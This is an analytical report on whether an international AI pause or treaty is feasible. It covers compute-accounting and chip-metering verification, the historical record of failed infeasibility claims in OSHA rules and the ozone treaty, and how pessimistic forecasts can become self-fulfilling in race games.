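The owner of a chip in a declared data centre could be using it to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method of telling the difference, "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a record of every job, outsiders check the records, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

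Suppose that an agreement limits each model to 10²⁶ operations, and that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Reaching the limit would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If auditors can confirm how 95% of them were used, the remaining 44 million are too few for a training run that reaches the limit, but if they can confirm only 90%, the remaining 88 million are enough. A country with ten such data centres would have 438 million unexplained chip-hours even at 95%, and could combine them in one training run. Better algorithms would make the problem worse, because a developer could build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

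Cloud companies already keep records of computing use for billing, but checking them is harder. Auditors could repeat part of a job and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with the developer's secrets. They could also try to recognise training from outside by its use of electricity and network connections. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy when operators were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to use against a government with ample resources.

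They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, inspectors could allow groups of 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because that takes little outside traffic, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access.

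Other proposals build the check into the hardware. A "guarantee processor", a secure device attached to an AI chip, could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. An on-chip meter would count operations and could stop the chip when its allowance ran out. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. One proposed meter would use 10,000 small security blocks and take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

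Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. Deployment would be slow even if every new chip had a meter. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, the share without a meter after *n* years would be 2⁻ⁿ, which is 50% after one year and about 6% after four. Unless owners retired or surrendered their old chips, a cheating government would still have as much unmetered computing power as it had at the start.

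The delay is also a problem because meters are easiest to introduce while only a few firms make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this period may end before the meters are ready, and argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors rely partly on seals that show when someone has broken them, and a chip that reveals tampering could serve the same purpose.

### Inside the companies

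A verifier with a perfect record of a company's computing still would not know what its researchers had learned. The company could keep to a limit on training and still discover a method that made the limit useless. A limit on the speed of AI research, which Amodei wants, would be especially hard to check from outside the company.

Embedded evaluators could see much more because they have employee-level access. Anthropic already works with some, so this approach needs no new technology. But a company that invites evaluators can decide what they see and whether they stay, just as each signatory of the September accord can choose its own auditor. A foreign government would want evaluators the company could not dismiss, and the company would want to keep its trade secrets from them. Negotiators would have to settle who employs the evaluators and what they may report, much as the drug industry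 and its critics argued over visits to vaccine plants.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which can expose many kinds of violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, came to light largely through defectors. But a government cannot count on insiders to reveal a violation, because they may approve of it or be afraid to speak.

An agreement might also require tests of each country's models. Testers would need to know that they were testing the same model the company used. Some Nvidia chips can run code in a sealed area that neither side can look into, which might confirm the model's identity without revealing its contents. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attack by a powerful state. They also warned that nobody yet knew how to test reliably for many important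 properties.

### How experts rate feasibility

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. Although the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research, inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. This conclusion therefore assumes "substantial political will". Anyone who doubts that the United States or China would open its data centres to the other can accept the technical judgment and still expect no agreement.

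Ansari's more recent ratings, from April 2026, cover 20 hardware mechanisms and use four grades:

- **Currently deployable:** a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** it is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is an idea with no clear way to build it.

Cloud billing records are in the top grade and on-chip meters in the third. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty that relies on remote checks, but a smaller one if both sides admit inspectors.

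Experts in an earlier survey were much more optimistic, partly because they were asked about easier measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures that AI companies could take, such as outside audits and incident reports. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, and could mark it as not yet technically feasible. At least 91% considered each measure feasible. The measure closest to a pause was a set of red lines, drawn by an outside body, that would trigger an immediate halt. Nearly all the experts (97%) thought it was feasible, and between 51% and 78% thought it would be effective, depending on the risk.

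These percentages are weak evidence about whether a treaty is feasible. Under the survey's assumptions, the law would require the measures and competent regulators would oversee them, which removes most of the political difficulty. The 91% figure also seems to include everyone who did not tick a box, even people who had given feasibility little thought. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the 2023 pause.

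Few of these ratings came with a test that could show them to be wrong, but most imply a prediction:

| Rating | What it would predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records are deployable now (Ansari) | Cloud companies could give a regulator usable records within months of an order | Records too incomplete to show who used large numbers of chips |
| On-chip meters require R&D (Ansari) | A chipmaker that starts in January 2027 has one ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 | A secure meter in 2027, or none by 2031 despite full funding |
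| A guarantee processor takes less than two years (Scher and Thiergart) | A funded team builds one that passes outside tests within two years | The team fails or needs much longer |
| Companies could halt at a red line (Uuk and colleagues) | A company under a legal duty to halt would be able to recognise the line and stop | Regulators and companies cannot tell whether a model has crossed it |

Scher and Thiergart's time estimate for the guarantee processor should be measured from the start of a serious effort, so the two years since they gave it count against it only if a capable team began work then. AI systems now do much of the companies' programming and may shorten the engineering, but factories will still need years to replace the chips already in use.

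Location checks may be the first to get a proper test. If the defence bill passes in December 2026 and keeps the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department will have to choose its methods by December 2027. Officials could then secretly move 100 chips to other countries and count how many the system flags, and how many correctly placed chips it flags by mistake.

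## How often claims of infeasibility prove wrong

Famous treaties and moratoria are too few to show how often experts are wrong when they call a measure infeasible, and historians remember the successes best. Estimating the rate requires a larger set of claims, ideally recorded before the outcomes were known. Researchers have assembled such sets for political forecasts and for the costs of safety rules, but there is much less evidence about restraint itself.

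### Political events that experts ruled out

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question as offering three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each one was.

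According to David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen.

Outcomes that the experts called impossible happened 15% of the time, which is very high if "impossible" is taken literally. The experts still did better than chance. One of the three outcomes had to happen, so outcomes picked at random would have happened a third of the time, more than twice as often. Rounding may also explain part of the error. If experts used only whole points, each worth 10%, someone who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to give it either zero or 10%.

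Epstein calls the experts "horrific forecasters", but Tetlock thinks reviewers often exaggerated how badly they did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that the experts struggled to beat forecasters from other fields and often did no better than simple extrapolation, but that the study never showed they were as bad as chimps throwing darts.

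Accuracy also varied with how the experts thought. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an introduction to a debate on expert forecasting, contrasts experts who applied one analytical tool to many subjects with a second group who had modest but real predictive insight. The single-tool experts were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible". The people who most readily say that a treaty cannot happen may therefore be worse than average at judging whether it can.

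The 15% figure does not transfer directly to treaties. Some party has to win an election, but governments need not sign any of the treaties on offer, so a proposed treaty probably starts with a lower chance than one of Tetlock's three outcomes. His data support the weaker conclusion that political outcomes experts call "impossible" happen now and then.

### Vinyl chloride

Safety rules are closer to the measures this report is about. When a government imposes a rule over an industry's objections, everyone can see whether the companies manage to comply.

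Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes and cable insulation. In January 1974 the B. F. Goodrich company told the American government that several of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer, possibly because of their work. In April the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), cut the limit on vinyl chloride in factory air from 500 parts per million to 50. In May it proposed to allow no detectable amount, which meant about 1 part per million.

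A working group of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association had already said in March that anything below 50 parts per million was "all but impossible to meet", as quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects such predictions. At the June hearings Joseph Fath, a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco, called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible". *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reports that he expected even a limit five times as high to cost at least $10 million and take two or three years of work. The industry offered instead to reduce the daily average to 10 parts per million by October 1976.

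OSHA's own consultant, the firm Foster D. Snell, also concluded that the makers of vinyl chloride and PVC could not stay below 1 part per million with existing technology, so the industry's doubts were not just a bargaining tactic. Peter Bommarito, president of the rubber workers' union, replied that new plants were able to meet the standard and that only the will was lacking. In its *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), OSHA admitted that it had no evidence that any of these manufacturers had already reached that level. It adopted the limit anyway, as an average over the working day, because workers' lives were at stake and it expected the companies to meet the limit eventually.

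| Source | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little, the industry's consultant | $65–90 billion a year and 1.7–2.2 million jobs | Immediate closure of every American PVC resin plant |
| OSHA's consultant | About $1 billion | Compliance with the rule |
| Later survey of the companies | $228–278 million | What they actually spent on compliance |

The first figure comes from *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine's report on the hearings. It isn't directly comparable with what the companies spent, because it is for a shutdown that never happened. The consultant's estimate of $1 billion is the fair comparison, and it was about four times too high. OSHA published no estimate of its own.

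The companies complied within 18 months, although the rule had allowed them seven years, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. They mostly did what people at the hearings had suggested, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the work. A new "stripping" process also helped. It came onto the market within a year and improved production while reducing workers' exposure.

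The claim that the industry could not meet the limit has been overturned. The limit is still in force, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

### Was vinyl chloride typical?

The Office of Technology Assessment compared predictions with outcomes for eight OSHA rules. In six of the eight cases, industry representatives had argued that compliance would be unworkable:

| Rule and industry studied | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Did compliance prove unworkable? |
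|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion | $228–278 million | No |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | No |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150 million | At most $20 million by early 1994 | Unclear |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | No |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | No |
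| Grain dust in elevators and mills, 1987 | $41–69 million a year | Unknown | No |

Companies spent little on the lead rule because they did not do most of what it required, which makes the forecast of its cost look like the greatest overestimate. By 1994 most plants still exceeded the old limit for lead in the air, which was four times the new one. Two technologies that OSHA had counted on never arrived on a useful scale. The smelters relied on respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene, and the lead in workers' blood fell markedly. The evidence on the industry's claim about lead is therefore **mixed**.

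That leaves five failed claims out of six. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 44% to 97%, but it assumes a random sample, and the office chose mostly controversial rules that people had expected to be hard to follow. The office argues that this choice strengthens its findings, which is right for adopted rules.

But OSHA could adopt a rule only after showing that it was feasible, so the proposals in the table had already passed that test, as well as political screening. The table leaves out proposals that were dropped without much notice. Two stricter limits that OSHA rejected give some idea of how well claims of infeasibility about such proposals might hold up. One was a cotton dust limit for yarn-making that was half the one OSHA chose. OSHA called it technically infeasible, and researchers who looked again several years later found no new controls that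 would have made it widely achievable. The other was a limit for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. Government scientists had recommended one-tenth of the final limit. OSHA rejected this because nobody could measure such low levels reliably, but within about three years scientists had demonstrated instruments that could.

Regulators can also be wrong when they call something feasible. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use sensors to start power presses, provided that an outside body certified the equipment. It expected many factories to adopt them, but hardly any did, because no outside body wanted to risk being sued.

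### Twenty-eight cost estimates

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is a larger comparison, covering 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. For the rest, the estimates were about right or the evidence was too poor to judge. The sample includes only rules whose actual cost somebody had later studied, and few rules get such a study.

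These were the regulators' own estimates. The researchers left out industry figures because companies may exaggerate for strategic reasons, so the 14 out of 28 does not measure how often opponents were wrong. A draft of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), mentions an older comparison, based on crude data, in which industry forecasts of pollution-control spending exceeded actual spending by somewhat more than the government's forecasts did.

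Some costs were lower than predicted because people adapted. In one case that Harrington and colleagues describe, officials expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three.

Other rules cost less than predicted because they achieved less than promised. Steel companies spent far less than expected on the 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because they did not fully comply. The researchers found that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. The large errors in total cost came partly from misjudging how much pollution a rule would remove. A low total cost is therefore weak evidence that a measure was easy, unless someone also checks that it worked.

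An industry that protests a rule may also win a delay and use it to find a cheaper method. When the rule takes effect and costs little, the protest looks mistaken, although the original estimate might have been about right if the government had acted at once.

Governments tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate the cost of things they build themselves. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of eight American cities whose officials underestimated the cost of new railways and overestimated how many people would use them. Both mistakes are possible with an arms treaty, because complying may cost companies less than they say and the inspection system may cost more than its supporters promise.

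All this evidence concerns claims that the tools for a safety measure don't exist or that the measure would be too expensive. It is almost no help in judging claims that the parties would refuse a measure, because OSHA did not need the companies' consent. The record of failed claims is relevant to the chip industry's doubts about location checks, which resemble the plastics industry's doubts in 1974, but much less relevant to whether the Chinese or US government would accept a limit on AI.

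### The ozone treaty

Phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) required both technology and agreement among governments. CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, opponents of controls argued that many uses had no adequate substitute. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later strengthened the treaty to require a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

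The opponents' claim had some basis in 1986, when nobody had a commercial method for making HFC-134a, the compound that later replaced CFCs in car air conditioners. But from 1991 most new American car air conditioners contained it. Companies that used CFCs as solvents mostly switched to other solvents or redesigned their processes to use less.

The EPA's cost estimates changed almost as quickly. Its 1986 estimates were generally too high, and its 1988 revision was more accurate. Harrington and colleagues score the 1986 version because it had more influence on the American decision to sign the treaty. If they had scored the 1988 version, they might have counted the EPA's forecast as accurate. Anyone compiling a failure rate has to make choices like this, which can change the result.

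The claim that industry could not replace CFCs in time is **overturned** for these main uses. But the politics were unusually favourable. The chemical company Du Pont owned patents on several promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win customers. A measure is easier to agree on when a leading producer can profit from it, and leading AI developers would have no similar chance to profit from a halt to AI development.

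### How many states would have the bomb

Early nuclear forecasts concerned whether states would refrain from acquiring the bomb. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were between five and seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never admitted to having any weapons. Today there are nine, not including South Africa, which built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

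Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons does not count as a failed claim of infeasibility, because he was arguing for restraint and did not say it was impossible. People sometimes cite the forecast as excessively pessimistic, but he qualified it with the words "unless we are successful", meaning in limiting the spread. Governments did try, and they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. The low number of nuclear-armed states could mean that the treaty and American pressure worked, or that most governments never much wanted the bomb.

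The gap between nine and 20 undermines the broader idea that every state able to build a powerful weapon will build it. It is weaker evidence that a determined government can be stopped, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite foreign opposition.

Tetlock's project collected more careful forecasts in 1988 and 1997, when it asked people how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists beat generalists on this question, though not on changes to national borders. They warn that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think. The result is still modest evidence that expertise helps on a subject close to arms control.

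They also describe a common error that affects claims of infeasibility. People underestimate how a small yearly chance adds up. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If a treaty has a 3% chance of being adopted each year, and the years are independent, it has a 53% chance of being adopted within 25 years. An expert could therefore be right each year that the treaty is unlikely to be adopted that year, yet wrong to say that it never will be. In practice, the same obstacle may block a treaty for decades, so the years are not independent and 53% is probably too high for most proposals.

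### Technologies that nobody pursued

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has collected examples of technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives to pursue them. One is deliberately cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Another is running vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which could speed up the development of some vaccines. Grace has also pointed to vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. An American regulation obstructed work on them from the late 1970s until the mid-2000s.

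Such examples show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds, because it succeeded in all of them, at least for a while. Estimating the success rate would also require a list of technologies that people tried and failed to hold back. Some of the examples may not show restraint at all. For example, companies build few nuclear power plants in some countries partly because the plants are expensive. Regulation accounts for some of that expense, but people disagree about how much.

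### The count that nobody has made

Nobody appears to have directly counted how often claims that a treaty or moratorium is infeasible prove wrong. Researchers would have to list every treaty and moratorium formally proposed in a given period, whatever became of it. For each one, they would record which experts called it infeasible and why, whether governments or scientists seriously tried it, and whether it was still working ten years later. The list would be hard to compile because nobody keeps a register of calls for a moratorium, which may appear only in a speech or an open letter.

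The result would also depend on which proposals the researchers counted. Suppose they found 500 proposals, of which 50 reached serious negotiations and 20 became working agreements. The success rate would be 4% of all proposals but 40% of those that reached serious negotiations. Critics and supporters of the next treaty could each quote an accurate figure that favored their side.

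## When calling a measure infeasible helps to make it so

An expert's judgment that a treaty or moratorium is infeasible can be self-fulfilling, meaning that it helps to bring about the failure it predicts. Suppose 450 of 500 proposed treaties and moratoria never reach serious negotiations. The experts who called those 450 infeasible will seem to have been right, but some of the proposals may have failed because governments believed the experts. Counting failures cannot show how often this happens, because the count doesn't distinguish hopeless proposals from ones that people gave up on too early.

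### The run on the Last National Bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how a false belief can lead people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, an imaginary bank in 1932 is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, which Merton called "a reign of error". He thought wars could start the same way, when two governments believe that war is inevitable, each arms itself for defence, and each sees the other's weapons as a threat.

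Biggs (2011), in the review *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so their expectation does not count as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs also allows the initial belief to be arbitrary rather than false, since there may not yet be a fact to be wrong about. This applies well to treaties, because whether two governments would keep to a pause may depend on what they come to expect of each other.

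Real banks rarely fail the way Merton's did. In *Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner studied about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Before federal deposit insurance, runs were common, but they mostly hit banks that were already insolvent. Runs on solvent banks can explain less than 8% of the failures in that period if closing a bank destroys none of its value, and up to 22% if it destroys a fifth. The economists consider both assumptions extreme. Their review of other evidence, *Bank Failures* (2026), also finds that failures almost always follow from a bank's poor finances.

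The same could be true of treaties. Suppose that without discouragement governments would seriously try 40 of 100 proposed measures, and 20 would succeed. Experts then call all 100 infeasible, so governments try only ten, and five succeed. The experts can point to 95 failures. Of those measures, 80 would have failed anyway, but the other 15, or about 16%, would have become working agreements without the experts' pessimism.

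### From judgment to failure

Dismissing a measure as infeasible can stop people from proposing it to the other side and learning how the other side would respond. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, suspects something like this is happening in AI. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei all warn of the danger while running companies in the AI race. She asks whether a pause would fail if the four of them agreed they wanted one, and what would stop them from talking to China's leader. These are good questions, but they don't show that an attempt would succeed.

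Pessimism can also keep people from building tools. A funder who believes no treaty will need inspectors has no reason to pay for inspection methods, and ten years later experts can truthfully say the methods do not exist. This may have happened with biological weapons, although governments had other reasons to keep inspectors out.

The other two routes depend on what people believe about each other. A government that expects its rival to cheat may prepare to cheat first. A legislator who thinks voters oppose a measure may not propose it, even if most voters support it.

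According to Biggs, a false belief of this kind takes hold more easily when nobody challenges it because the person who holds it has power or recognised expertise. It also helps if somebody gains by spreading the belief, or if acting on it would do little harm if it is wrong while waiting could do great harm if it is right. All of these conditions can apply to the claim that an AI pause is infeasible. The people who make it include heads of AI companies, who are recognised experts and whose business a pause would interrupt. A government may also lose more by wrongly trusting a rival than by wrongly distrusting it.

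### When expectations decide the outcome

Imagine two rival governments that must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the government making the choice:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to *p* + 2. Pausing is therefore at least as good when

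4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

Suppose that each government thinks the other is 75% likely to pause. Pausing then has an expected value of 3 and racing 2.75, so both pause and each gets 4. If an expert persuades both that the likelihood is only 60%, pausing has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and each gets 2. The forecast prevents the pause, even though the governments' preferences haven't changed and the expert thought each of them more likely than not to pause.

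Many pessimistic forecasts would have made no difference. If the expert had lowered both governments' estimates from 95% to 75%, the governments would still have paused. If their estimates had started at 50%, they would have raced even without the forecast.

If racing against a pauser is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is always more than 4*p*. Even a government that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a gloomy forecast does no harm because the deal would have failed anyway. More generally, if racing against a pauser is worth *t*, and *t* is less than 4, pausing is best when

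*p* ≥ 2 ÷ (6 − *t*).

At *t* = 3.5, a government needs to be 80% confident that its rival will keep the agreement. If governments came to believe that the winner of an AI race could not control what it had built, *t* might fall to 1, and 40% confidence would be enough. Warning governments about this danger can therefore make an agreement possible even if they trust each other no more than before.

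Even when racing against a pauser is worth 5, expectations can matter if the governments choose repeatedly. Suppose that each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, that each government can see what the other did, and that a government willing to pause does so until the other races, then races in every later round. If both are willing, each can expect a total of 8. A government that always races against a willing rival gets 5 in the first round and can expect 2 from later rounds, a total of 7. Against a rival that always races, a willing government can expect a total of 2, while one that always races can expect 4. Pausing is then best if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to be willing, the same threshold as before. But this works only if each government can see when the other races and the race lasts for several rounds. If one round of racing gives a government a permanent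 lead, its rival has no chance to retaliate.

Experts disagree about which of these situations AI developers are in. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that if the payoffs meet certain conditions, each developer does best by racing whatever the others do. He has computer-checked proofs of what follows from such payoffs, but no proof can establish that companies and governments value the outcomes that way. He also notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races partly as stag hunts, like the first example above. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

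### Misjudged support

People can badly misjudge what others would accept. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to guess what percentage of Americans supported each of four major climate policies. National polls that described the policies in the same words found 66% to 80% support, but the average guesses were only 37% to 43%. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low.

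Politicians have more reason than most people to know what voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed candidates for American state legislatures in 2014. About 21% replied, or 1,803 people, more than a third of whom already held office. Each estimated how many people in their district agreed with several statements, and the researchers compared the estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans. Some of the results from the two studies are:

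| Who guessed | Policy | Actual support | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (Sparkman and colleagues) | Tax on fossil fuel companies, returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Public | Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Politicians (Broockman and Skovron) | Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Politicians | Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Politicians | Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

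The politicians overestimated support for conservative positions, whether those positions meant fewer restrictions or more. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear disproportionately from conservative voters. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, 2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Of those whose estimates they could compare, 81% made the same mistake. But conservatives in those countries did not consistently contact politicians more often than liberals did, so the cause remains uncertain. In Canada and Germany, politicians also thought voters were more liberal on immigration than they were.

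We therefore can't assume that officials underestimate support for every safety measure. Limits on AI have supporters and opponents in both American parties, so officials could overestimate or underestimate support for them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites 2023 polling in which about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause. Researchers could ask members of Congress to estimate support for such a pause among their own voters, then poll those voters.

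Experts who never run for office may misjudge the public in another way. The Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes a study by Alexander Furnas of government officials, lobbyists and media figures. They all assumed that the public agreed with them more than it did. If AI experts make the same mistake, those who think a pause is unwise will tend to overestimate public opposition to it.

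Most of these studies measure mistaken beliefs, not their effects. Mildenberger and Tingley's *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017) is more relevant to treaties. In March 2015 they asked Americans about the climate agreement that the United States and China had announced four months earlier. Among the public, 64% expected the United States to meet its goals and 47% expected China to. Among 1,054 scholars of international relations, the figures were 48% and 37%. The survey can't show which group was right, but the scholars, who are more likely to advise a government on a treaty, were more pessimistic.

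Mildenberger and Tingley also told a random part of their public sample that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. This raised support for the agreement by an average of 0.35 points on a 0–10 scale. Part of the increase seemed to come from changed beliefs about whether the Chinese expected their own country to comply. The effect is small, but it shows that learning about the other side can change how people view an agreement.

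A German experiment tested beliefs about feasibility directly, with weaker results. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues surveyed 2,801 people before the 2021 election and showed half of them polls reporting large majorities for climate action. Those who saw the polls thought parliament slightly more likely to pass three of four climate measures, by at most 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and these effects had gone about two weeks later. The polls did not change people's own views of the policies. Germans had not underrated support much, so there was less of a mistake to correct than in the United States.

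Legislators may respond more strongly, because their jobs depend on voters. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll, or a few dozen calls from voters, changed how legislators voted. But the Niskanen Center describes a study by Adam Thal in which politicians overestimated their voters' money troubles and kept the same policy opinions after learning the facts.

### Talk of an AI race

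*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI race with China influences policy, because officials and companies use it to oppose regulation at home and it reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should beat China through innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

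Such statements don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had spoken of a race. Cruz might oppose European-style rules anyway and cite China because the argument persuades people. Biggs raises the same difficulty about one of Merton's examples, in which white Americans denied Black children a good education, supposedly because they thought the children were less intelligent. He suspects that this belief mainly served to justify hatred and fear. If so, correcting it would not have given the children a better education.

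Talk of a race has not prevented all support for a slowdown either, since several heads of competing AI companies backed one in September 2026. Researchers could get clearer evidence by randomly assigning congressional staff to read about an AI proposal with or without a passage on the race with China. They could then see whether the passage changed the staff's view of the proposal or only their estimate of its chances.

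### Warnings that provoke action

A gloomy prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies will have this effect if its complaint about missing tools leads somebody to build them. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have helped limit that spread, though nobody can say by how much.

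Whether a claim of infeasibility discourages people or prompts them to act probably depends on whether it leaves them something to do. If an expert says that nobody has yet built a reliable inspection device, someone could fund work on one. Saying that Beijing will never agree gives listeners no task, unless the expert also explains what might change the Chinese government's position.

### False hope

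False hope can also do harm, so experts should not sound hopeful just to make a measure more feasible. In the first example, where racing against a pauser is worth 3, suppose an adviser persuades a government that its rival is 80% likely to pause, when the true chance is 30%. The government pauses, which is worth 1.2 on average, although racing would have been worth 2.3. If the adviser instead says 30% when the true chance is 80%, the government races, which is worth 2.8 on average, although pausing would have been worth 3.2. The government therefore loses 1.1 from false hope and only 0.4 from false gloom. But the loss from gloom is much larger if it spreads to the rival, because two governments that would both have paused then race and get 2 each instead of 4.

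False hope can also produce misleading evidence in its own favour. Biggs writes that Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and each satisfied customer attracted others. One of his agents had 17 investors in January 1920, and about 20,000 people invested in the scheme that July. It collapsed within weeks. A treaty without inspectors, like the one under which the Soviet biological weapons programme grew, can gain unearned trust in a similar way, because every year without a known violation looks like success.

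Campaigners who pursue a hopeless treaty also use up time and political goodwill that they could have spent on something achievable.

Negotiators can make an agreement less dependent on trust, without exaggerating its chance of success, by protecting a government that keeps it when its rival cheats. In the first example, suppose inspections reveal cheating early enough for the government that paused to resume work, so that pausing alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Pausing is then worth 2*p* + 1, and a government needs to think its rival only 50% likely to pause, instead of 67%.

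### Testing whether the judgment was the cause

Deciding whether a judgment caused a failure requires asking what would have happened if people had believed something else and nothing else had changed. Biggs uses this test to identify self-fulfilling prophecies. If a company opposes a pause because a pause would reduce its revenue, persuading its managers that a pause is feasible would not change what they do, so their disbelief is not the cause.

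Merton described a case that was something like this test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and of many jobs, had little choice but to take strikers' places. Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which suggests that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking that unionists used to justify it.

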